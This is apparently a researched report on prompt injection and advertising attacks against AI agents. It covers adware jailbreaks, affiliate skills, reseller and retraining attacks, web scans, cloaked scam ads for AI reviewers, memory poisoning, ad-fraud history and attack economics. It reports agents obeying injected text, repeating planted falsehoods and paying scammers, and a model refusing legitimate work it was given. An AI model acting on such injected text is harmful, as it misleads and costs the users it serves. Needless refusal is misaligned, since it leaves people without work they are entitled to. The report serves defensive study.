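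Wei and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 three fake compliance alerts on similar-looking web pages. Two told the agent to update a record. The agent recognized the problem and left the records alone, although it quoted the attacker's value while rejecting one of the alerts. The third alert gave no instruction and only stated, falsely, that two values didn't match. The agent accepted this and repeated it in a report to an executive. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they are relevant to advertising because advertisements mostly make statements, and a model that has learned to reject instructions may still accept false statements.

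Familiar files also got less scrutiny. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a harmful script without rereading the file when the script replaced one already in the workspace, but it read and refused to run a similar script that arrived as a new file. A harmful update to a trusted package, such as the one to postmark-mcp, could go unchecked for the same reason.

### Add-ons whose payload is an advertisement

In November 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point described Haiou, an add-on that made OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, advertise. Haiou is a jailbreak, a set of prompts that tries to make a model do things it would normally refuse. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026) reports that Haiou had been on the code-sharing site GitHub since July 10 and that 403 users had starred it.

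Haiou also edits the file of standing instructions that Codex loads in every session, so the change persists. After that, a simple greeting makes Codex promote a particular gateway, a paid service that passes requests between a user's software and a model provider. Check Point calls this "prompt adware" and thinks the free jailbreak is probably meant to attract customers to the gateway. People in mainland China have a reason to want such a service because Codex is not officially available there.

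In the Russian-language report *Скачали джейлбрейк для Codex?*, Antipov (2026) adds that the bundle forbids the agent from testing the advertised website for security flaws. The bundle also comes encrypted, which makes its instructions hard to read before installation.

The known harm is small. In *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk*, Drimel (2026), who leads malware analysis at Check Point, reports no sign that the gateway is malicious or that Haiou stole company data. An advertisement in reply to "hello" is also easy to notice. Drimel worries that the same method could quietly bias technical advice or recommendations. A developer who asked which database to use would have little reason to suspect the instruction file.

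Check Point also tested the bundle on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5. The model recognized the prompt injection and refused to follow it. So a model can reject an instruction even when it comes from a trusted file, although one test doesn't show how reliably it will do so.

A ClawHub skill called money-radar put advertising into the advice it gave. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the skill posed as an adviser on foreign banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any question, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from a website. The skill's instructions required the agent to use the links on that list every time, which earned the publisher a commission.

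The publisher could edit the list at any time to alter the agent's recommendations, without changing the installed skill. A hotel skill could similarly recommend whichever Lisbon hotel paid the highest commission that week, and the recommendation would look to the user like the agent's own opinion.

### Resellers and altered models

Someone between the user and the model can insert advertising without publishing a tool or a skill. Guo, Tang and Huang (2025), in *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents*, describe two ways to do this, which they call advertisement embedding attacks. They say they first noticed the problem in underground markets, where sellers offered models altered to send people to gambling sites.

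Paid content can enter an agent through a reseller of access to a commercial model. The reseller receives the user's request, adds hidden instructions and a list of things to promote, and forwards the result to the provider. It can also edit the answer on its way back. In a demonstration, Gemini 2.5 followed the added instructions and recommended a fictional gambling site to a user who wanted investment advice. The gateway Haiou promotes could make the same kinds of changes, though Check Point found no evidence that it alters requests or answers.

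The other way is to retrain an open model and upload it for others to download. Guo and colleagues retrained Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 on planted answers. This took an hour on one consumer graphics card, and the models then reproduced almost all of the planted answers. This shows the models memorized the answers, but not that they could work advertisements naturally into other conversations. The planted answers included falsified history and hate speech, which would quickly expose the model, whereas a real advertiser would leave the model's other answers unchanged.

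The researchers added a high-priority instruction to reject product recommendations and similar insertions as a defense. They report that it worked against resellers but not against retrained models, though they give no success rate. A reseller could also get around the defense by deleting the instruction, if it came from the user, or by adding the advertisement after the model had answered.

### What registries check and what they miss

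After ClawHavoc, ClawHub added two automatic checks, VirusTotal and ClawScan, and began blocking downloads of skills that they flagged as malicious. VirusTotal runs files through many malware detectors, and ClawScan analyzes the skill's code. Unit 42 looked at how well this worked between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that people could still download:

- Two led to programs that steal data from Macs. They used almost the same fake requirement as the ClawHavoc skills, but one passed the automatic audit and the other had no verdict.
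- One hid its malicious command in a file with 22 megabytes of padding. Many scanners skip files that large.
- One was money-radar.
- One made agents pool their users' cryptocurrency so that its operator could profit from launching a new token.

ClawHub removed all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. The five cases show that the checks missed a known trick as well as new ones, but they don't show how common such skills are. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, also sells products that protect against them. In June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

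Better scanning should catch more of the malware, but it is less suited to money-radar, whose purpose was to recommend products and collect commissions, as many honest websites do. A scanner can find the affiliate links, but someone still has to decide whether the skill disclosed them and whether they distorted its advice. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *signal-intel* (2026), an audit of one skill, lists prompt injection, passwords left in the files and malicious network activity among the threats checked, but not undisclosed sponsorship.

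A registry that reviews a skill only once also can't check what the skill will download later, and it can't read an encrypted bundle like Haiou without first unpacking it. Unit 42 recommends that companies verify publishers, read a skill's files line by line and watch for connections to undocumented addresses. Watching connections might have exposed money-radar. It would help less against a hotel skill that openly fetches listings from its publisher, because the skill is expected to make that connection. Limiting what a tool may do wouldn't stop biased listings either.

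Registries could also publish evidence of how well tools perform. Faghih and colleagues argue that training models to ignore sales language can't fully solve the problem, because a description need not reflect what the tool does. They suggest giving agents records of how each tool behaved for other agents, collected by a trusted third party or a decentralized system. This would make unsupported claims less useful but give dishonest owners a reason to buy fake usage, much as some hotels buy fake reviews.

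## What injection attempts have been found on the open web?

Researchers searching the web for text written to control AI agents have found thousands of examples. Most are pranks or attempts by site owners to disrupt the AI systems that collect their content. A few are scams, including a fake advertisement with hidden instructions for an AI ad reviewer. But none of the field studies reports that anyone bought an ad to inject instructions into an agent.

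Finding planted text shows only that someone attempted an attack. Researchers can test whether the text works on a particular model, usually in a simple agent they built. A successful test doesn't show that a real user lost money or data, and the main studies identify no such victim.

### Large scans

In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched Common Crawl, a public web archive, for prompt injections. Each monthly snapshot of the archive holds two to three billion pages. Google's researchers first looked for phrases common in injections. They then used the Gemini model to judge whether each match looked out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Without these last two steps, most of their matches would have been articles about prompt injection.

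Most of the real injections were pranks, guidance for AI summarizers, promotion of the site owner's business, or attempts to keep agents away. One site lured agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data or delete files, and most of those looked like experiments or jokes. One promotional injection seemed to come from automated search engine optimization software, which could add injections to many sites without their owners writing them.

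Google found 32% more malicious cases in its February 2026 snapshot than in its November 2025 snapshot. It didn't publish the counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Each snapshot also covers a different set of pages, which might explain part of the change.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed injections on about 8 pages per million and on 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites).

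Other researchers have searched text that people rarely see. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined headers, the technical information that a server sends with each page. Browsers don't display headers, but an agent's tools may pass them to the model. Signals Corps, the security company where Andrews works, also studied llms.txt files, in which site owners describe their sites for AI systems. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers a larger set of these files. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for hidden text on GitHub, where coding agents read bug reports and comments that anyone can post.

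| Study | What the researchers searched | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages | 32% more malicious cases in three months, no counts |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses | 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages |
| Andrews | Headers of 217 million web responses | 7,959 sites addressing AI systems, 30 of them with injection attempts |
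| Signals Corps | llms.txt files of 113,457 sites | 2 injection attempts |
| Common Crawl | 584,107 llms.txt files | 102 promotional files, 4 with genuine injections |
| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub posts | 43 attacks |

The counts aren't directly comparable. One server setting can put the same text on thousands of pages, so the 12,075 injections may come from only a few hundred people.

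Khodayari and colleagues added examples from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought their total to 15,387. More than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense. Another 1,040 promoted content or a product, and only 13 were meant to extract data.

The researchers attributed 81% of the injections in the archive to site operators and 2% to people commenting on sites. Another 18% were in material that outsiders write and a platform publishes, such as job postings and marketplace listings. This group is most like paid content, since sellers often pay for a better position, but the researchers didn't count paid listings separately.

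Most text written for AI systems is harmless. Of the 7,959 sites in Andrews' study, 7,271 used headers to direct agents to another resource, such as an llms.txt file. On most of the 30 sites with injection attempts, the attempts were pranks. In Common Crawl's study, 2.5% of the llms.txt files advertised the site's own domain name for sale, so honest sales pitches to machines were thousands of times more common in that study than injections. Few agents may see these pitches, however, since Common Crawl cites an earlier study in which 97% of llms.txt files received no requests.

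An llms.txt file can also expose agents to an attack that its author never intended. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes a scan of sites belonging to defense contractors and other large companies. On 120 of them, the files pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful and published harmless packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them, which happened within an hour. For little more than the price of a domain name, an attacker could do the same, and a large company's file would then direct agents to the attacker's package or site.

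### A scam advertisement written for an AI reviewer

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes a scam advertorial, an advertisement written to look like an article. This is the case closest to a bought advertisement. The page offered military-style glasses at a fake discount and included invented reader comments.

The page also contained 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that review advertisements. The hidden text pressed the reviewer to approve the ad and falsely stated that a compliance team had already checked it. Some copies were too small to see or matched the background color, and others were in several languages or in code. A script added one copy after the page had loaded, when a quick security scan might already have finished. Repetition helped the scammer because only one copy had to get past the filters and reach the model.

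The injection targeted the ad reviewer. If the reviewer approved the page, the scam would reach ordinary people. The same method could help an attacker place an ad written to hijack agents. None of the ads in the laboratory experiments had to pass a review, but this case suggests that a reviewer based on a language model might also be vulnerable.

Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled a working ad reviewer, and it doesn't name an ad network that received or carried the page. The finding is good evidence that a scammer tried to deceive AI reviewers, but it doesn't show whether the attempt succeeded or whether the scammer ever paid for placement.

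Attempts to get past AI moderation made up 9.5% of the aims Unit 42 recorded, though it doesn't say how many it recorded. Other pages were designed to make agents spend money, for example by subscribing to a service, buying running shoes for $45 or sending $5,000 through PayPal.

Other security companies have found some of the same pages, so adding the companies' counts together would exaggerate the number of attackers. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes a search by Forcepoint. According to SC Media's *AI agents weaponized through indirect prompt injection intrusions*, one of Forcepoint's examples was the $5,000 request, on a domain that Unit 42 also lists. Zscaler also found the running shoe site.

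### Search poisoning and a fake software license

Search poisoning means manipulating search results so that a harmful page ranks highly. In July 2026, Zscaler described two campaigns that combined it with hidden instructions for agents. The first was a payment scam.

The scam targeted coding agents. The attacker invented a Python software library called requests-secure-v2 and built a site that looked like its documentation. The attacker claimed in hidden text that a certain error meant the developer needed a $3 license, and repeated the claim in the page's structured data, a summary that search engines use to interpret a page and some agents may trust more than ordinary text. An agent that believed the claim could pay by card or send a small amount of cryptocurrency. The site produced a fake license key after a cryptocurrency payment.

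The attacker filled the page with keywords about installing software and fixing errors to attract visitors. In Zscaler's example, a search for the fake library's name found the page, but that name is easy to rank for because no real software has it. An agent would first have to come across the name, perhaps through one of the attacker's ten GitHub repositories linking to similar sites. In searches about ordinary programming problems, the page would have to compete with real documentation. The attacker relied on unpaid search results, but a sponsored result could avoid that competition.

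In the second campaign, a site imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official DeBank site and rank it first.

Zscaler tested both campaigns on 26 models. For the first, it built an agent that could browse and make payments with simulated money. For the second, it removed the payment tool and asked the agent which sites to trust.

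| Test | Models fooled, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Fake license | 4 (Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Fake DeBank site, with the official site also supplied | 0 |
| Fake DeBank site among other web sources, without the official address | 1 (GPT-5.4) |
| Fake DeBank site alone | 1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

Like the most effective ad in AdInject, the license scam presented a harmful action as a step the task required. Zscaler made the scam more likely to work by giving its agent no spending limit and telling it to operate independently. Many real agents ask the user before paying, although a busy developer might well approve a $3 payment. Zscaler doesn't say how often it repeated each test, so a model that refused once might pay on another attempt.

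The DeBank results suggest that having a trustworthy source for comparison helps an agent a great deal. A user can provide one by naming the official site, but someone who asks for a good hotel in Lisbon usually can't, because no official answer exists.

Zscaler reports no victims. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the scam requested, so they may have come from earlier crimes. Because card payments leave no public record, the wallet can't show whether any agent bought the license. The scam could also have fooled people, because the site showed human visitors the same payment options.

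### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Many assistants save facts about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. Memory poisoning means planting entries there without the user's informed consent. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were doing this to get more recommendations. It usually worked as follows:

1. A company put a "Summarize with AI" button on its website or in an email.
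2. The button opened the user's own assistant with a message already filled in.
3. The message asked for a summary of the page, and also asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
4. If the assistant saved this, it could favor the company in later conversations.

Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. It found 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the companies sold security products. The most aggressive messages contained whole paragraphs of marketing text for the assistant to store. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that supply ready-made buttons and are marketed as a way to get more citations in AI answers.

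These messages have an advantage over text on a web page because the model receives them as the user's own words. Huang and colleagues used this method to get past even the models that had resisted every ad. Their attacks aimed at harmful actions, whereas a request to remember a company looks innocent, so a model has little reason to refuse it.

Suppose someone planning a trip clicks such a button on a Lisbon hotel's blog. Weeks later, they ask the assistant to book a room, and it finds a saved note that they trust this hotel. The instruction from the button now covertly influences the assistant's choice, though the booking site may contain nothing suspicious. A test that removed the hotel's paid placement would miss this effect unless it also cleared the assistant's memory.

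A button on a company's own website isn't paid content, but the company could put the same link in a sponsored article or an ad. An entry planted that way might keep influencing the user long after the campaign ended.

Microsoft counted attempts and didn't measure whether any assistant changed its recommendations. It reports that the attempts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviors reported earlier no longer worked. Its examples of harm are hypothetical. Users can check whether their own assistant was affected by reading its saved memories, and can delete any they don't recognize.

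### Do the attempts work?

Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they found and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. They presented each page in four formats, which gave 5,200 trials. The models followed the injection in 81 of these, or 1.6%. In six cases, a model recognized the malicious instruction and still followed it.

Models followed 3.9% of injections when they received only the page's plain text, and 1.1% when they received its HTML code. The code often shows that text is hidden, which gives the model a reason not to follow it. Small models given plain text followed the most injections, at 8.0%. Converting a page to plain text may also remove the frame or layout that identifies a banner as an advertisement, though the researchers didn't test this.

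Nakibly and Babo tested all 43 attacks from GitHub on newer models, using simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, carried out 8 of them at least in part. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra carried out none. Developers often choose small models for jobs repeated many times, such as sorting every new bug report. Ad platforms have the same reason to use small models to review ads, so the models that process the most hostile text may be among the most vulnerable to it.

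Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 tests, which blocked the attack but left the legitimate task undone. The hidden text did not cause all of these refusals, since the model still gave no answer in six tests after the researchers removed it. A dishonest hotel might exploit this by placing suspicious text near a rival's listing so that agents give up on the page.

A user's wording can lead a model to follow injected instructions it would otherwise ignore. In Andrews' tests, three Claude models running in Claude Code ignored planted headers by default, but when prompted to follow the site's instructions, they acted on the headers in seven of nine runs. Asking an agent to follow the instructions on a checkout page is a similar request.

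These tests use only attacks that researchers found, and many of those were crude. A low success rate is weak evidence of how well an attack would work if a careful attacker tested the ad on several models before paying to run it.

### Has anyone bought an ad to inject an agent?

The field studies contain no case of an attack delivered through paid content. Attackers may have had little reason to pay, because a web page or a GitHub comment costs almost nothing, and until recently few agents could spend money. Google expects attacks to become more common as agents grow more capable and attackers automate their work.

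These studies would also probably miss such an ad. Many websites choose ads when a visitor loads the page, based partly on who the visitor is, so an archive of mostly static pages captures few of them. Google runs one of the largest advertising networks, but its study used a public archive instead of the ads that customers had submitted. Records of rejected ads would be a better source.

An attacker can also show agents something different from what other visitors see. Andrews found 139 sites with a header recording whether the site had classified the visitor as an AI system, and 136 of them had classified the archive's crawler as one. This doesn't prove that the sites served the crawler different content, but classifying visitors is the first step in doing so. An attacker who can identify a particular company's agent could show the attack to that agent and a clean page to the archive.

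Injections may be more common where sellers compete for an agent's choice than on ordinary web pages. Nakibly and Babo cite a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of real resumes, over a thousand times the rate Khodayari and colleagues found for web pages. Job applicants know that software may read their resumes and that its assessment matters to them. Hotels on a booking site will have a similar incentive to add injections if agents begin to make many of the bookings.

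Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe, including Google, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Signals Corps. Nakibly and Babo work for Radware, another security company. These companies benefit when customers take the threat seriously and tend to lead with their most alarming examples. Their overall findings are more believable because several reported mostly harmless text, and because Khodayari and colleagues and Common Crawl, who had less commercial interest in the threat, found a similar mixture.

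The scans can't measure covert influence. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 99% of injections tried to replace the model's task, partly because the researchers searched for phrases that attempt this. A hotel can pay for the top position and write a flattering description without using any such phrase. To detect the influence of that content, researchers would have to run paired tests on live booking sites.

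## What does the history of ad fraud teach?

Criminals have used online advertising to infect computers, swindle people and bill companies for ads that nobody saw. The industry built its clearest safeguards against billing fraud, which cost its own customers money. Ads that harm the people who see them have proved harder to stop, and they earn money for the platforms that carry them. An ad that attacked an AI agent would be similar, because the agent's user would suffer the harm and the platform would still be paid for the view.

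### The chain from advertiser to publisher

In advertising, a publisher is anyone who sells space on a website or app. Facebook and other large platforms sell their own space, but automated auctions sell much of the rest. Suppose a hotel wants to advertise on travel sites:

1. The hotel or its agency loads the ad into buying software, with a budget and a description of the people it wants to reach.
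2. When someone opens a page on a travel site, the site's selling software offers the empty slot to one or more ad exchanges. The offer includes the page's address and some details about the visitor.
3. The exchange passes the offer to many buying programs, which bid for their advertisers.
4. The winning ad loads in the visitor's browser, often from a server that belongs to yet another company.

All this takes a fraction of a second, and nobody in the chain sees the whole process. The hotel gets a report of where its ad ran but can't watch the pages load. The travel site knows which exchange pays it but usually doesn't pick the individual ads, and two visitors to the same page may see different ones. The exchange sees the offer and the bids but may have no independent proof that the slot is on the page named in the offer. It also can't be sure that the page the ad links to will stay the same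 after it has been checked.

Resellers can hide even more. In China, Meta sells most of its ads through 11 large agencies, according to Reuters articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. These agencies recruit smaller ones, whose advertisers never deal directly with Meta or the large agencies.

### Malware on reputable sites

Malvertising is the use of advertising networks to deliver malware or fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice charged the Belarusian Maksim Silnikau and two other men with using ads and other means to send malware and scams to millions of people between October 2013 and March 2022.

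One of their alleged tools was the Angler Exploit Kit. An exploit kit checks a visitor's browser for known security flaws and uses one to install malware. According to The Record's *Belarusian cybercriminal behind Ransom Cartel gets 16-year prison sentence*, Angler's ads silently infected visitors to legitimate websites, so avoiding disreputable sites didn't protect people. The Record reported when the charges became public that Angler accounted for 40% of all exploit kit infections at its peak. The indictment's list of victims includes companies that sold and distributed the ads, since the campaigns defrauded them too.

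Prosecution was slow. Police arrested Silnikau in Spain in July 2023, almost ten years after the alleged scheme began. The 16-year sentence was for a ransomware operation, which locked companies' files and demanded payment. In another case, the U.S. Department of Justice accused a Ukrainian, Oleksii Ivanov, of conspiring to expose millions of people to infected ads (*International “Malvertiser” Extradited from the Netherlands to Face Hacking Charges*).

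Better browsers probably did more than the courts to reduce these silent infections. Browsers began updating themselves and dropped old add-ons such as Flash, whose flaws exploit kits had relied on. A malicious ad could still reach a reputable site, but it could infect fewer computers. These changes did nothing against ads that persuade people to hand over money, because those ads don't need a browser flaw.

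### Cloaking

Cloaking means showing reviewers or crawlers one page and the intended victims another. When someone opens the link in an ad, the scammer's server can check the visitor's internet address, browser and country. The server sends a harmless page to visitors that look like an ad platform's review software and the scam to everyone else. A platform can respond by visiting from ordinary home connections and comparing the pages it receives, but the scammer can then look for other signs of a reviewer.

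Reuters reported that Propellerfish, a consultancy Meta hired in 2024 to study its Chinese ad business, found technology firms selling software that hides advertisers' identities and makes fraudulent ads look innocent. Propellerfish also found people using AI to forge documents in case Meta asked for proof of identity. MediaPost's *Meta Fights Child Sex Abuse Ads With AI* (October 2026) described a new language model that Meta uses to find harmless-looking ads suspected of secretly leading to illegal material. Such a model may be vulnerable to hidden text like that in the scam advertorial Unit 42 found.

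It's hard to tell whether cloaking has declined. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* gives no separate figure for it. The report's largest category, with more than 1.29 billion ads blocked or removed, is "abusing the ad network", which under Google's policies includes cloaking, malware and other ways of evading review. Even a separate figure would leave out the cloaked ads that Google didn't catch.

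Some scammers may not need to cloak. In November 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz bought ads on Facebook and Instagram through resellers, whom he told that he meant to break Meta's rules. The ads asked people if they wanted to earn 10% a week, an obviously unrealistic return. They began to go live within 20 minutes, ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people.

The resellers gave Horwitz access to accounts with special protection. When Meta's software flags an ad from such an account, the ad stays up until a person reviews it, which can take days or never happen. Horwitz had confirmed in an earlier test that Meta often shuts down flagged ads from ordinary advertisers immediately.

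To catch a page that shows its hidden instructions only to agents, a reviewer would have to visit it posing as an agent, and probably as several different ones.

### Methbot and 3ve

Click fraud means faking clicks on ads to collect money from advertisers. Two of the best-documented schemes, Methbot and 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), similarly faked ad views. In both, the operators ran what looked like an advertising network, invented websites and used machines in place of human viewers. The figures below come from the indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* (2018).

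| | Methbot | 3ve |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | September 2014 to December 2016 | December 2015 to October 2018 |
| Machines | More than 1,900 rented servers | More than 1.7 million infected computers |
| How the traffic passed for human | Fake mouse movements, fake Facebook logins and 650,000 internet addresses registered as homes | The computers belonged to real people, who didn't know about the hidden browsers |
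| Cost to advertisers | More than $7 million | More than $29 million |

Methbot's servers made it appear that ads were running on more than 5,000 real web domains. Another scheme, 3ve, used more than 10,000 counterfeit websites and made between 3 and 12 billion requests a day to sell ad space, according to White Ops, the security company that investigated it with Google.

Until then, fraudsters whose schemes were exposed usually went unpunished and soon started again, according to AdExchanger's *Why The DOJ Finally Cracked Down On Ad Fraud*. This time, police in three countries arrested three of the eight men accused. The FBI took control of 31 domains and searched 89 servers.

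The arrests shut down two operations but didn't stop advertisers from paying for automated traffic. The research company Adalytics later found that brands' ads were being served to bots that identified themselves as bots, which should be the easiest to filter out.

### Ads.txt and sellers.json

Methbot could sell space on other people's websites because buyers had no easy way to check who was allowed to sell it. The IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, introduced a file called ads.txt in 2017 to fix this, and a companion called sellers.json in 2019. They work together as follows:

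1. A publisher puts a plain text file called ads.txt on its website. Each line names an exchange or other selling company, gives the account number of an authorized seller there, and says whether the publisher controls that account or a reseller does.
2. Each exchange publishes a sellers.json file, which lists the account numbers it deals with and, in most cases, the businesses behind them.
3. When a buyer receives an offer of space on the publisher's site, it looks for the exchange and account number in the publisher's ads.txt file. If they aren't there, it can decline to bid.
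4. If they are there, the buyer can look up the account in sellers.json to see who will be paid.

Suppose a fraudster claims to be selling space on a well-known newspaper's site through account 7741 at some exchange. The newspaper's file doesn't list that account, so a buyer that checks the file will refuse the offer.

A fraudster can still create a website, list a genuine account in its ads.txt file and send bots to look at the ads. A careless publisher may authorize a dishonest reseller, and sellers.json lets some businesses keep their names confidential. Both files help only if buyers check them.

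The files identify who is selling the space but contain nothing about the ad that will fill it, which is the more important limit for agents. A malicious ad could pass through a chain in which every seller is genuine and every account number matches. In 2021, the IAB Tech Lab proposed a corresponding list of buyers, buyers.json, which would help a publisher trace a bad ad to whoever bought the space but wouldn't check the ad's words either.

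### Who gains from stricter review?

Advertisers had a strong reason to demand ads.txt, since Methbot was taking their money. A platform has less incentive to act when an ad harms its users, because it earns money from the ad and may bear little of the harm.

In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. In another document, Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that level, it charged suspected scammers more to win its ad auctions.

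Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it also counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that in tests the higher prices reduced scam reports and slightly reduced Meta's ad revenue. The last point counts against the suspicion that Meta raised the prices to profit from scammers.

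According to other documents, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers in early 2025 wasn't supposed to take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. Stone said this wasn't a hard limit. Some of the biggest spenders could also collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

Checking advertisers' identities works fairly well. In Meta's own tests, this immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in places that required it, such as Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's government reports a 96% fall in investment scam ads, but it also introduced fines and its own software to scan ads. Some of the harm moved to other countries, where Meta showed the ads it had blocked in Taiwan more often.

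Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, and at first decided to do so only where the law required it. It now aims to get 90% of its ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March (Meta, 2026). Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers, but this figure isn't comparable with Meta's because it measures the share of advertisers rather than revenue.

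On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor taken effective measures against it (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $9.9 billion based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Meta's internal documents anticipated penalties of at most $1 billion, far less than it expected to earn from the ads, so a fine near the limit would change its financial incentive.

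### What the removal figures leave out

Platforms answer criticism by publishing how many ads they remove. Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. In the same year, Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads of all kinds, including 602 million for violations closely associated with scams. Google's total was 63% higher than in 2024, while the number of advertiser accounts it suspended fell by 36% to 24.9 million (EMARKETER, *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers*). Google attributes part of this to more accurate enforcement, and says it wrongly suspended 80% fewer advertisers.

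A rise in removals could mean better detection or more bad ads. Google also says it stopped more than 99% of these ads before anyone saw them, but the rest could still be as many as 83 million ads. The percentage also leaves out the ads Google never caught.

Meta's 159 million removals in a year also can't be compared directly with its estimate of 15 billion scam ads a day, because the first figure is the number of separate ads and the second is the number of times people see them. A better measure would be the share of all ad views that go to ads later found to be harmful. Assessing the risk to agents would also require platforms to report how many rejected ads contained text addressed to AI systems.

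### What would an attack on agents cost?

A rough calculation shows when it might pay to attack agents through ads:

cost per success = price of 1,000 views ÷ (1,000 × share of viewers that are agents × success rate)

Suppose 1,000 views cost $25 and 1% of viewers are agents. Both figures are assumptions. The success rate of 13.9% is the average for ads across the eight models that Huang and colleagues tested on simulated websites. Then 1,000 views reach 10 agents and produce 1.39 successes:

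25 ÷ (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.139) ≈ $18

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change | Successes per 1,000 views | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | $18 |
| The platform doubles the price to $50 | 1.39 | $36 |
| Only 0.1% of viewers are agents | 0.139 | $180 |
| Every agent runs GLM-5V-Turbo, the most vulnerable model (38.1%) | 3.81 | $7 |
| Every agent has a 1.7% success rate | 0.17 | $147 |

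The last rate is roughly the highest consistent with the attackers' complete failure against GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the true rate is close to zero, the attack isn't profitable at any realistic price.

The price assumption may be a little high. Horwitz planned to spend about $300 and reached more than 20,000 people, or no more than $15 per thousand if he kept to his budget. The 1% assumption is probably too high for an average website. Agents made up only about 1.7% of AI traffic, which is only part of all traffic, according to HUMAN Security figures relayed by ClickFortify. But agent traffic had grown almost eightyfold in a year, and a page that compares hotels may attract many more agents than a typical page.

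At $18 per success, an attack is profitable only if each success brings in more than $18. The $3 software license scam that Zscaler found would lose money at that price, and even at $7. A $5,000 transfer, like the one requested on another page, would be profitable at every price in the table.

Ad review adds less to an attacker's cost than one might expect. Horwitz's resellers charged $30 or less to set up an account. At $30 each, an attacker would spend $300 to get one working account if the platform closed nine of every ten before their ads ran. If that account bought 20,000 views, the cost per success would rise from $18 to about $29. Review would deter the attacker much more if the platform also caught the surviving account after a few hundred views, because the $300 would then buy less than one success on average.

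### How far the comparison goes

An attack on agents through ads would use the same chain as malvertising, and the attacker could hide behind the same resellers and cloaking. Identity checks, higher prices and arrests should therefore make attacks on agents harder and more expensive, as they did for other fraud.

But agents are more likely than people to share a weakness, because millions of them may run the same model. An ad that works on one agent may therefore work on many. Exploit kits had a similar advantage when most people used the same browser add-ons. Attacks can also carry over between models, as the TRAP experiments showed.

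Sharing also helps the defenders, because when a provider improves a model on its own servers, every agent that uses the new version benefits at once and users don't have to install anything. Developers who stay on an old version or run an open model on their own machines don't get the improvement. A fix for a model is less complete than a fix for a browser, because training only makes a model less likely to follow a bad instruction.

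The victims' ability to complain may matter as much as the technology. The advertisers that Methbot cheated were companies with money at stake, and Google and White Ops helped the FBI investigate. An agent's user, however, may never find out that an ad did harm. A company that sells both the assistant and the ads has somewhat more incentive to prevent attacks than an ordinary ad network does, since an attack would damage its own product.

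### When agents click on honest ads

Agents can also cost honest advertisers money, because many advertisers pay for each click and an agent may click on an ad that no person sees. The industry calls clicks and views that don't reflect genuine human interest "invalid traffic", and platforms normally don't charge for the invalid clicks they detect. Google's *Description of Methodology* explains that outside accountants audit how the company counts valid and invalid clicks.

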